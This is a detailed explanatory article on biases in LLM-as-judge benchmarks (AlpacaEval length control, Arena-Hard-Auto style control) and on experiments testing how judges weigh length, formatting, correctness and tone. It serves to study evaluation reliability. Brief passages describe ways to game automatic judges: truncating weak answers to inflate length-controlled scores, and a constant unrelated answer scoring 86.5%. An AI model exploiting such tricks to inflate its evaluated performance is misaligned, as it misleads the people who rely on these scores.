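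The correction worked much better for some models than for others. Mixtral's three corrected scores are nearly equal, but Claude 2.1's still rise by 12.1 points from concise to detailed, compared with 15.2 points before the correction. This is partly because win rates are compressed near 0%, and the corrected scores lie further from it. On the log-odds scale, which undoes this compression, the correction removed nearly 80% of GPT-4 Turbo's range but only about 40% of Claude 2.1's. The rest may be length bias that the correction missed. It may also be a real difference in quality, because a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

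### How AlpacaEval's length control works

To estimate the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, which predicts the chance that the judge prefers the tested model m to the baseline b on prompt x:

P(m preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

s = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

The first part of s, θ_m − θ_b, is the model term. It is a difference in strength, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and has the same value on every prompt.

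In the second part, the length term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on this model depend on length. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length has less effect. For example, tanh(1) is 0.76, tanh(2) is 0.96, and tanh(3) is almost 1.

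The last part, the instruction term, accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than at others. Here γ_x measures how hard prompt x is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how much the tested model's chances depend on that difficulty. The term explains variation in the verdicts that would otherwise be noise, which makes the other estimates more precise.

With M models and N prompts, the regression estimates 3M + N parameters from MN verdicts. For 120 models and 805 prompts, that is 1,165 parameters and 96,600 verdicts. Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two stages. They first fit it on all the models together, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1, and keep only the prompt difficulties γ_x. They then use those difficulties to estimate the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. They also use cross-validation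 and a penalty on large coefficients to keep the regression from fitting noise.

The length-controlled win rate is what this regression predicts when d is 0 on every prompt. The length term then vanishes, and the software averages the remaining predictions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of 1 / (1 + e^(−[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]))

Suppose a chatbot has a model term of −0.5 and a φ of 0.9, and σ is 800 characters. A benchmark with three prompts would give these results.

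| Length difference | tanh(d/σ) | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted chance of winning | With the length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +800 characters | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.3 | 61.9% | 45.0% |
| +1,600 characters | 0.96 | 0.87 | −0.3 | 51.7% | 31.0% |
| −400 characters | −0.46 | −0.42 | 0 | 28.6% | 37.8% |
| Average | | | | 47.4% | 37.9% |

The correction lowers the chatbot's score by 9.5 points because the chatbot usually writes more than the baseline. On the third prompt, where the chatbot wrote less, the correction raises its score.

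Like a raw win rate, the corrected score is 50% when the baseline is compared with itself, and a score of 38% becomes 62% when the tested model and the baseline swap roles. The first property holds because the two strengths cancel, the two ψ values cancel and the length difference is 0, which makes s equal to 0. The second holds because the model, instruction and length terms all change sign when the roles are swapped. The length term changes sign because d does and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Adding another term that changes sign under the swap, such as a difference in the number of lists, would preserve both properties.

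The regression can separate length from strength only if the length difference varies from prompt to prompt. If a chatbot's answers are always longer than the baseline's by at least three standard deviations, tanh(d/σ) is close to 1 on every prompt, and the length term is nearly constant, like the model term. The data then determine the sum of the two terms, but how that sum is divided between them depends mostly on the penalties.

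### Truncated answers and other ways to correct for length

A correction that helps short answers gives developers a reason to shorten bad ones. Dubois and colleagues tested this with GPT-4's answers. They cut every answer to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate of the truncated set was 3.7%, but a regression without a special penalty on the length coefficient φ gave a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. All the losing answers were short and all the winning ones were of normal length, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length.

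The remedy is a weak penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model term first, and to length only when the model term can't fully explain them. The penalty reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate, and had almost no effect on the scores of ordinary models. But the three older GPT-4 versions on the leaderboard had length-controlled win rates of 30.2% to 38.1% with their answers intact, so this trick would have lowered GPT-4's score. A developer who chose more carefully which answers to cut might do better.

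Users of AlpacaEval had proposed two simpler corrections, and Dubois and colleagues put both through the same tests.

The length-balanced win rate splits the prompts into those where the tested model wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less, then averages the two groups' win rates with equal weight. Suppose a model wins 40% of the 700 prompts on which it wrote more and 20% of the 105 on which it wrote less. Its raw win rate is 37.4%, and its length-balanced win rate is 30%. The smaller group's win rate gets half the weight even though it has a standard error of about 4 points. A developer can exploit this by truncating nearly every answer, because the few answers still longer than the baseline's are excellent and their win rate gets half the weight.

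The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length between the model's answers and the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions and got the best results from a scaled logistic curve. The quotient is no longer a win rate. For example, if the divisor were the ratio of the two lengths, a model that won 60% of the time with answers half as long as the baseline's would score 120%.

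| Score | Spread across the concise, usual and detailed versions | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 |

Length normalisation resists truncation better than length control does, and it doesn't require a regression. But Dubois and colleagues chose length control for the leaderboard because it did better on their other measures and its scores can still be interpreted as win rates.

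### Style control on Arena-Hard-Auto

Arena-Hard-Auto has a broader correction that also covers markdown, the symbols that a chat window turns into headers, bold type and lists. The method comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which applied it to the human votes on Chatbot Arena. It adds four style terms to the Bradley–Terry regression, for length in tokens, headers, bold elements and lists. The predicted log-odds that answer A beats answer B become

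(strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z compares the two answers on one feature. It starts from the relative difference

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

which the program then normalises so that the coefficients are comparable. The program estimates the strengths and the four coefficients together, and the leaderboard ranks the models by strength alone. As in AlpacaEval's method, this amounts to setting the style differences to zero.

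The relative difference is only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Li and colleagues prefer it for Arena-Hard-Auto because it separates these two cases. AlpacaEval's length term would give both gaps the same value, since it starts from the absolute difference. The relative difference works less well for markdown, because an answer with one bold phrase and an answer with twenty both get the maximum value of 1 when compared with an answer that has none.

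In the human votes, LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If the features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the length coefficient means that an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the votes between equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain lists, so this higher coefficient included part of the effect of length. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the features.

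Li and colleagues apply the same regression to the judge's verdicts on Arena-Hard-Auto, but they use the density of markdown per token instead of the count. They tested it on three models, using separate system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) to request as much detail as possible, as much markdown as possible, no markdown, or a chatty manner. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo. Each cell below shows the score before and after style control.

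| Instruction | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 → 41.7 | 78.6 → 75.5 | 23.1 → 33.2 |
| Detailed | 53.5 → 39.8 | 80.0 → 71.2 | 25.6 → 28.9 |
| Much markdown | 44.9 → 34.9 | 74.5 → 69.3 | 22.0 → 27.9 |
| No markdown | 37.5 → 39.9 | 61.7 → 62.5 | 18.0 → 30.4 |
| Chatty | 44.3 → 39.5 | 68.2 → 61.5 | 17.1 → 27.3 |

The request for detail made Llama's answers 38% longer and raised its score by 9 points, but after style control the detailed version scored slightly below the ordinary one. The other two models gained only 1.4 and 2.5 points from detail, although their answers grew by 42% and 29%. The chatty version of Gemini wrote 11% more than the ordinary one but scored 10.4 points lower. Li and colleagues don't explain why Llama 3.1 70B scores 44.5 in this experiment and 55.7 on their main leaderboard, so only comparisons within the experiment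 are safe.

Asking for extra markdown made little difference to Llama's score and lowered the other two models' scores. Forbidding markdown lowered all three scores by 5 to 17 points, but it also made the answers 14% to 21% shorter, so the test doesn't separate the judge's preference for formatting from the effect of length. Style control removed most of Llama's loss and about half of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Gemini still lost 13 points, down from 17, which suggests that the ban made its answers worse in a way the four features don't measure.

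Li and colleagues conclude that changes in length or markdown can't game the style-controlled scores. For the instructions they tried, that is right: with style control, every model scored best with no instruction at all. Three models and four system prompts are a narrow basis for a general claim, though, especially since developers can also train a model towards a style. Across the models on the benchmark, style control lowered the Pearson correlation between score and average answer length from 0.36 to 0.19. (Pearson's correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line.)

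In these experiments, AlpacaEval's length control corrects too little and Arena-Hard-Auto's style control corrects too much. On AlpacaEval, five of the six models still scored higher after length control when they gave details. On Arena-Hard-Auto, all three models scored 1.9 to 4.3 points lower after style control when they gave details. AlpacaEval's penalty on φ could explain part of this difference, since it shrinks the estimated effect of length. The style regression may also overstate that effect. It estimates a separate strength for each model, so its coefficients come from variation between prompts. They are large if a model does better on the prompts where it writes more. But a model may write more on the prompts where it has more to offer. The regression would then attribute too much of the model's success to length alone, and subtract too much from a model that writes at length on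 request.

### Whether length is part of quality

Both corrections assume that no other influence on the verdict varies with answer length. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the verdict partly because some models write more and the judge rewards the extra length. They want to measure only the direct effect of the model. A regression can estimate that effect if the assumption holds. But if longer answers also contain more useful facts, φ includes the value of those facts, and setting the length term to zero removes it. LMSYS acknowledges the same problem in its own method and gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better.

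Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges reward long answers because those answers usually contain more information. They divide an answer's quality into desirability, which covers such things as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer. They estimate information mass by conditional entropy, which measures how much the text adds given the prompt.

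To test this, they changed GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval, again with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. When they pasted each answer three times in a row, which tripled the length without adding information, the win rate fell below 50%. It also fell below 50% when answers were full of broad, unrelated details. When they asked for brief or detailed answers without repetition or unrelated details, the win rate rose with the amount of information. So even in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo didn't reward every kind of added length. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of information from that of length, because the detailed answers had more of both.

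Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo answer within five ranges of length. Its usual answers averaged 364 words.

| Words requested | Average words written | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The raw win rate stops rising somewhere beyond 700 words, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overlong answers losing desirability. The length-controlled win rate is much flatter up to that point and then drops by 18 points. Quality is unlikely to explain such a sharp drop, since the raw win rate fell by only 4 points. At 913 words, nearly every answer is far longer than the baseline's, so the regression may have had too little variation in length to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

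The paper's strongest evidence against length control comes from 25 raters in the technology industry who compared the same answers. Five raters judged each part of the dataset.

| Version of GPT-4 Turbo | Preferred by human raters | Judge's win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| With a prompt for detail, relevance and logic | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

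The raters disliked the concise answers even more than the judge did. Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. Over all nine cases, the judge's raw win rate differed from the human win rate by 3.9 points on average, and the length-controlled win rate differed by 13.6. The raw win rate is therefore the better predictor of how often people will prefer a model's actual answers to the baseline's, at least for changes of this kind.

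Length control estimates how a model would compare with the baseline if their answers were equally long, and Dubois and colleagues list the assumption that one would want this comparison as a limitation. The human votes don't refute that estimate, because the raters never saw answers of equal length in that comparison. The votes also don't show that the extra length made the answers better, since the raters may share the judge's preference for long answers. AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncorrected because they had found similar biases in people. They changed their minds when models on the leaderboard exploited length more than they thought human preferences would allow.

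Votes also provide evidence on the other side, since length control brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. The two findings are compatible. Hu and colleagues changed the length of one model's answers by asking for more or less content. The models on a leaderboard differ in length partly because of how developers trained them, and some of the extra text in longer answers may have little value to users. Length could then be a good sign of quality among one model's answers but a poor one when comparing different models.

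Length control raised Claude 3 Opus's win rate from 29.0% to 40.4%. Claude's answers averaged 1,388 characters, while the baseline's averaged 2,049. The higher win rate estimates how the judge would treat answers that Claude didn't write. That is useful to a developer who plans to adjust a model's verbosity, but a user who takes the model as it is gets the shorter answers. Their length could be a drawback or a convenience, and neither win rate measures reading time.

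Hu and colleagues propose matching lengths instead of correcting for them afterwards. Their variant, AdapAlpaca, has five sets of baseline answers, one for each range of length in the table above, and compares each answer with a baseline answer from the same range. On the three versions of GPT-4 Turbo, the judge's win rates differed by about 1 point on average from those of human raters who saw the same matched pairs.

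Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and tends to make its answers longer. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2, an open model, DPO raised the average length from 184 to 267 words and the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.3 points. On AdapAlpaca, which compares answers of matched length, the gain was 7.0 points. The two smaller versions gained 4.7 and 6.5 points on AlpacaEval, and 3.2 and 5.1 on AdapAlpaca. Matching lengths therefore reduced the gain by only 1.3 to 1.5 points in all three cases.

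A drawback of matching is that models are no longer all compared with the same baseline answers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer into a given length can change its quality. If GPT-4 Turbo is worse at writing 900 words than 500, a long-winded model has an easier baseline to beat than a model that writes answers of moderate length. Judging by the raw win rates in the table, the five baselines seem to differ a lot, though most of that could be the effect of length itself.

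### Tests on newer judges

The experiments above used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, as the judge. Researchers have since tested newer judges on pairs of answers that differ mainly in length or format.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Bias was measured as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer at −0.12. Soumik also truncated one answer in each of 25 further pairs, and all five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4, chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

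Formatting had a larger effect than length. Soumik showed five judges the same content in markdown and in plain prose. Four strongly preferred markdown, with scores from +0.40 for Llama to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. People can find formatted text easier to read, so preferring it isn't necessarily an error. But two human annotators who read 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The human sample is tiny, but the gap is wide. The judges' preference also fits Li and colleagues' results, where models lost points if they dropped markdown and gained little if they added more to answers that already had it.

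Results for length differ between studies. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench and correlated each judge's verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers. Every correlation was below 0.011, and they conclude that verbosity bias is now much smaller than in the 2023 literature. Their figures give only weak support for a decline, because the 2024 models in the sample, such as GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B, were also near zero. The low values are also surprising, because if better answers tend to be longer, even a perfect judge's verdicts should correlate somewhat with length. The measure may be missing something. Soumik's pairs are a better test because they deliberately vary the length of one answer.

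Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested how padding affects five judge models released in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used 500 questions from mathematics and science tests. Each question had two correct answers, one clearer than the other. They had GPT-4 Turbo pad one answer with relevant but redundant sentences, and instructed the judges to ignore length. They then counted how many verdicts the padding changed beyond those that changed when they sent the same prompt again.

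Padding the better answer turned all five 2026 judges against it often enough to meet the study's criterion for bias, which is at least 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo, included for comparison, rewarded padding. The newer judges did not follow the instruction to ignore length, but many readers would also rate an answer lower for repetition. A judge that penalizes padding looks unbiased if researchers pad only the worse answer, as an earlier benchmark did.

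Newer judges may still reward text that merely sounds informative. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports an experiment with fifteen judges and short statements of known quality. Some statements had an added clause that sounded authoritative but had no content. The judges penalised obvious filler but could favour statements with these clauses. On this account, they are biased towards apparent substance, which word count measures poorly.

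These tests show that the size and even the direction of the length effect depend on the judge. A regression can handle this, because a judge that scores long answers lower gets a negative coefficient, and setting the length term to zero then raises the scores of wordy models. But a correction can also make results less accurate when there is little to correct. In the fifteen-judge experiment, Claude Haiku's verdicts identified 93% of the truly best items before correcting for elaboration and 87% after. None of the tests shows how a 2026 judge treats extra length that contains real information, which was the main point in dispute between the two views of length control.

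## Experiments on correctness, tone and the judge's criteria

Correctness and tone are harder to measure than length and markdown, which developers can count and put into a regression. To find out how much correctness and tone affect a judge's verdicts, researchers have had judges grade each quality separately, and have edited answers to make them wrong or rude.

### Grades on separate criteria

For *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues rewrote the instructions for Arena-Hard-Auto's judge. They asked it to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict on the usual five-grade scale. They told it to use no other criteria and not to favour longer answers, but didn't specify how much each criterion should count.

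Four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) scored several OpenAI models, several versions of Llama 3 8B (a small open model from Meta) and OPT-125M (a tiny Meta model from 2022). The table shows how closely the chatbots' scores on each criterion correlated with their overall scores, averaged over the four judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score | Standard deviation across judges |
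|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.04 |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.147 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.128 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges favour style and completeness over the other criteria. They think this explains why one version of Llama 3 8B, whose answers they call verbose, didactic and blandly polite, ranked above GPT-4.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a judge that writes all six grades in one reply may form a general impression and grade every criterion to match, which psychologists call a halo effect. The template defines good style as varied, creative and conversational, without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. Yet the sample answer from the top-scoring chatbot opens with "What a fantastic idea!", consists mostly of lists and ends with a summary. Given the correlation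 of 0.999, that chatbot must have scored well on style, so the judges probably weren't applying the definition.

The choice of chatbots also raises the correlations. GPT-4 writes better answers than OPT-125M by almost any standard, so even a judge that graded each criterion perfectly would give GPT-4 higher scores on most of them.

Feuer and colleagues also ran a factor analysis on 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments, looking for a few underlying quantities that could account for the correlations among its scores. The largest factor explained 41% of the variance and drew about equally on completeness, correctness and style. A smaller one explained 12% and drew mostly on correctness. GPT-4o therefore sometimes graded correctness separately, but its scores on the three criteria usually rose and fell together, which doesn't show that style outweighed correctness.

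### Answers with errors or a changed tone

Editing the answers gives better evidence about what causes a score to change, because the chatbot, prompts, baseline and judge all stay the same. Feuer and colleagues made several altered sets of answers from their top-scoring Llama model. For one set, they changed one important fact in each answer. For the others, they asked GPT-4o mini to rewrite the answers without changing the factual claims. They also used GPT-4o mini as the judge, to save money.

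| Change to the answers | Loss of score | What a score of 40 would become |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% | 36.8 |
| One factual error per answer | 13% | 34.8 |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% | 14.8 |
| Sarcastic and rude | 96% | 1.6 |

GPT-4o mini penalized these sarcastic answers far more than these wrong ones, but the two kinds of edit differ greatly in size. In the published example, a user asks about building a chatbot that answers questions from CSV and PDF files. The wrong version changes one line of a long answer so that it recommends formatting the data inconsistently, while the sarcastic version jeers at the user in nearly every line. Many people would mind the jeering more than the bad line. A fairer comparison would put an error in every paragraph, or a single rude remark in an otherwise polite answer.

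The compressed answers lost useful content as well as words, because the rewriting prompt included instructions to remove helpful tips and all comments in code. Feuer and colleagues also didn't ask people to compare the edited answers, so the experiment can't show whether the judge was more lenient towards errors than a human reader would have been.

The same judge didn't reward every superficial sign of quality. When Feuer and colleagues added genuine references to a chatbot's answers, its score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary. In a more extreme test, Zheng, Pang and colleagues gave the same answer, unrelated to the prompts, every time and obtained a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 (*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, 2025, first released in 2024).

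### Comparison with tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety

Developers often cite win rates as evidence that a training method improves accuracy, reasoning or safety. Feuer and colleagues checked this against tests with known answers. They started with the rankings of eight leading models on two collections of such tests, LiveBench and HELM.

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
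| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.40 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures is stronger than these figures support. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.42 to 0.86, and the interval for the correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0.25 to 0.96.

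A training experiment by Feuer and colleagues is more informative. They combined 19 existing tests, with 152,380 data points, into a benchmark called SOS-Bench. They then used DPO to further train three versions of Llama 3 8B, each already trained on a different set of example conversations. Each table cell gives the score before and after DPO.

| Example conversations | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
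|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

(Another table in the paper gives 46.8 instead of 48.5 for the last safety score.)

The Magpie model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto more than doubled and its safety score rose by 5 points, but its knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. The changes in instruction following are all smaller than the margins of error, about 3.5 points each way. In all three cases, a higher win rate did not mean greater knowledge.

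The results don't show that the higher win rates were undeserved. Because DPO trains a model on preferences, it should raise scores on a preference benchmark more than on a test of facts. The answers may have become clearer or more helpful in ways that SOS-Bench doesn't measure, and they may also have become longer.

### How much of the verdict the criteria explain

In a follow-up, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how well a judge's grades on the five criteria predict its own overall verdict. They converted the grades to numbers from 1 to 5 and fitted a regression:

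overall = β₀ + β₁ · correctness + β₂ · completeness + β₃ · safety + β₄ · conciseness + β₅ · style + error

The share of variance the regression explains is 1 minus the ratio of its error variance to the variance of the overall grade. A second version adds squares and products of the criteria, so that a mistake can, for example, count for more in an incomplete answer. The unexplained share in the table comes from this second version.

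| Judge | Explained by the plain sum | Explained with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70.3% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.8% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 45.9% | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 39.4–40.0% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26.0% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 9.5–12.6% | 87.4–90.5% |

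QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B are open models with 32 billion parameters. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow the criteria they receive, and that much of the resulting ranking may be noise.

However, the 2025 template instructs the judge to decide for each task how much each criterion should matter. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and the judge counts only correctness there, while the other half ask for prose and it counts only style. If the two grades vary independently, a regression with one set of weights explains 50% of the variance, even though the judge followed the template exactly. The figures in the table come from regressions that use the same weights for every prompt.

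Missing grades also affect the figures. When the software can't find a grade in the judge's reply, it records "no preference". This happened with 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's grades in the two runs without reasoning, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o mini's. That many missing grades can't account for 90% unexplained variance by themselves, so DeepSeek-R1-32B's grades on the criteria do seem to have predicted its verdicts poorly.

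A high explained share doesn't prove that a judge is good either. If a judge picked each verdict at random and copied it into every criterion, the regression would explain its verdicts completely.

Feuer and colleagues also found that the criteria explain 99.8% of the variance in Arena-Hard-Auto's final scores. They argue that converting verdicts into a ranking hides the noise in those verdicts. But averaging over 500 prompts is supposed to cancel random noise. A regression with five criteria can also fit the scores of about a dozen chatbots closely by chance.

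### Whether the judge tells its criteria apart

The follow-up's other measurement, which Feuer and colleagues call psychometric validity, combines three statistics from the design of psychological tests.

- Cronbach's alpha is high if the chatbots that score well on a criterion for some prompts also score well on it for others.
- The heterotrait–monotrait ratio divides the average correlation between grades on two different criteria by the typical correlation between grades on the same criterion. At a ratio of 1, a correctness grade resembles a style grade as much as it resembles another correctness grade. The usual limit is 0.85.
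- The cross-loading ratio comes from factor analysis. It is high if each criterion belongs mainly to its own underlying factor.

They rescale all three, take the harmonic mean of the last two, and average the result with alpha. They then reduce the score in proportion to the share of missing grades.

Alpha was about 0.9 or higher for correctness, completeness and style with all four judges. But the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the judges, exceeded 0.93, which suggests that the judges were grading nearly the same thing under different names. Conciseness was more distinct but had little effect on the judges' overall verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no usable safety grade in 33% of cases, often because it wrote that safety didn't apply. The measure counts this as a failure, although it is a reasonable answer for many coding questions.

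The halo effect could account for much of the overlap. In a separate run, Feuer and colleagues had the judge grade one criterion at a time. The scores changed considerably, but the ranking of chatbots stayed mostly the same, so the researchers think that asking for all the grades at once is not the only cause of the problem.

The statistics also depend on the answers being judged. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten facts. A version of alpha for yes-or-no grades was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. In a simulation with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu accepts that comparing four judges on one benchmark, as Feuer and colleagues did, removes this influence.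 But the judge with the highest alpha may not be the most accurate, because clustered errors can raise alpha.

### Whether a preference should follow the criteria

Defenders of win rates can reply that a general preference need not be a sum of grades. One wrong figure can make a tax calculation useless, however clear or friendly the answer is, while correctness hardly matters in a birthday poem. This is a good reply to the figures on unexplained variance, which depend on one formula fitting every prompt. It is a weaker reply to the editing experiment, which needs no formula. The researchers made every answer wrong in one important respect, and the score fell by only 13%.

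Another reply is that Arena-Hard-Auto is meant to predict human votes, and voters respond to style too. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a program that used only surface features such as length and punctuation predicted 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, where guessing would get 50%. Voters may like those features, or better answers may tend to have them. In the comparison of eight models above, Chatbot Arena's correlations with LiveBench and HELM were only 0.65 and 0.68, so a judge that matched the voters perfectly would also have given different results from those tests.

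Human graders can also show halo effects. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares twelve LLM judges of school essays with trained human graders. It measures how much grades on different criteria still correlate after a statistical model accounts for essay quality. This remaining correlation averaged 0.26 for the LLM judges. For human graders, it was 0.07 or less on one essay set but reached 0.26 on another.

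These replies support using a win rate to predict which answers people will like, but not as evidence of accuracy, since voters can miss errors too.

### Tests on newer judges

Chen and colleagues tested seven small or inexpensive judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on edits to scientific claims. Some edits made a claim go beyond its evidence, for instance by dropping the "may" from "may improve performance". Others changed only the formatting, word order or tone. Three people labelled the edits, and the researchers used only those that the majority agreed had the intended effect. Both kinds of edit are small, which avoids the mismatch in the 2024 experiment.

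On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on the edits that altered the claim, changing its verdict on 56.1% of them. The judges reacted to 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers, such as a change from "some" to "all", and 21.0% of removed hedges. They reacted to only 5.3% of changes in tone, although none of these resembled the jeering in the 2024 experiment. The results suggest that a judge can be largely unaffected by changes in style and still miss changes in substance, but they may not carry over to general preferences between chatbot answers because these judges were instructed to assess scientific claims.

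Newer judges also give different weights to the same qualities. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes. They made a separate request for each attribute, which reduces the risk that one grade influences the next. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which advice on home workouts was better, yet all 19 found the same answer more specific. Across the data, when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute.

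Agreement was much lower for correctness. Judges who chose different winners agreed 66.0% of the time on which final answer was more correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy. Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute counted in each judge's verdicts. These weights predicted about 82% of a judge's choices and were stable when estimated from different halves of the data, but they varied between judges. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, empathy had a larger weight than correctness. In 21 disputed cases, seven human raters also agreed far more on attributes (92.8%) than on winners (57.6%), which fits the view that preferences depend on more than assessing the attributes correctly.

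LLM judges can be inaccurate even when they grade one criterion at a time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash this way. On yes-or-no checks of chemistry answers, the three matched the teaching assistants' labels 76% to 79% of the time. On graded ratings of chatbot replies, they matched the human labels exactly 39% to 55% of the time, while a program that always gave the same grade matched 60%. The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of graded criteria. More expensive models from the same companies repeated many of the errors. Some of the disagreement with the human labels may come from rating habits that the instructions didn't mention, because most of the judges graded more harshly than people did.

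Part of the remaining weakness comes from how judges use the information they detect. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that when open models give a wrong verdict, their internal activations often still contain the information needed for the right one. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's comparisons on the 87 attributes but learned new weights for them from human and other reference labels. Agreement with those labels rose for all 21 judges, from an average of 66.5% to 72.0%.

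## Experiments that change the baseline

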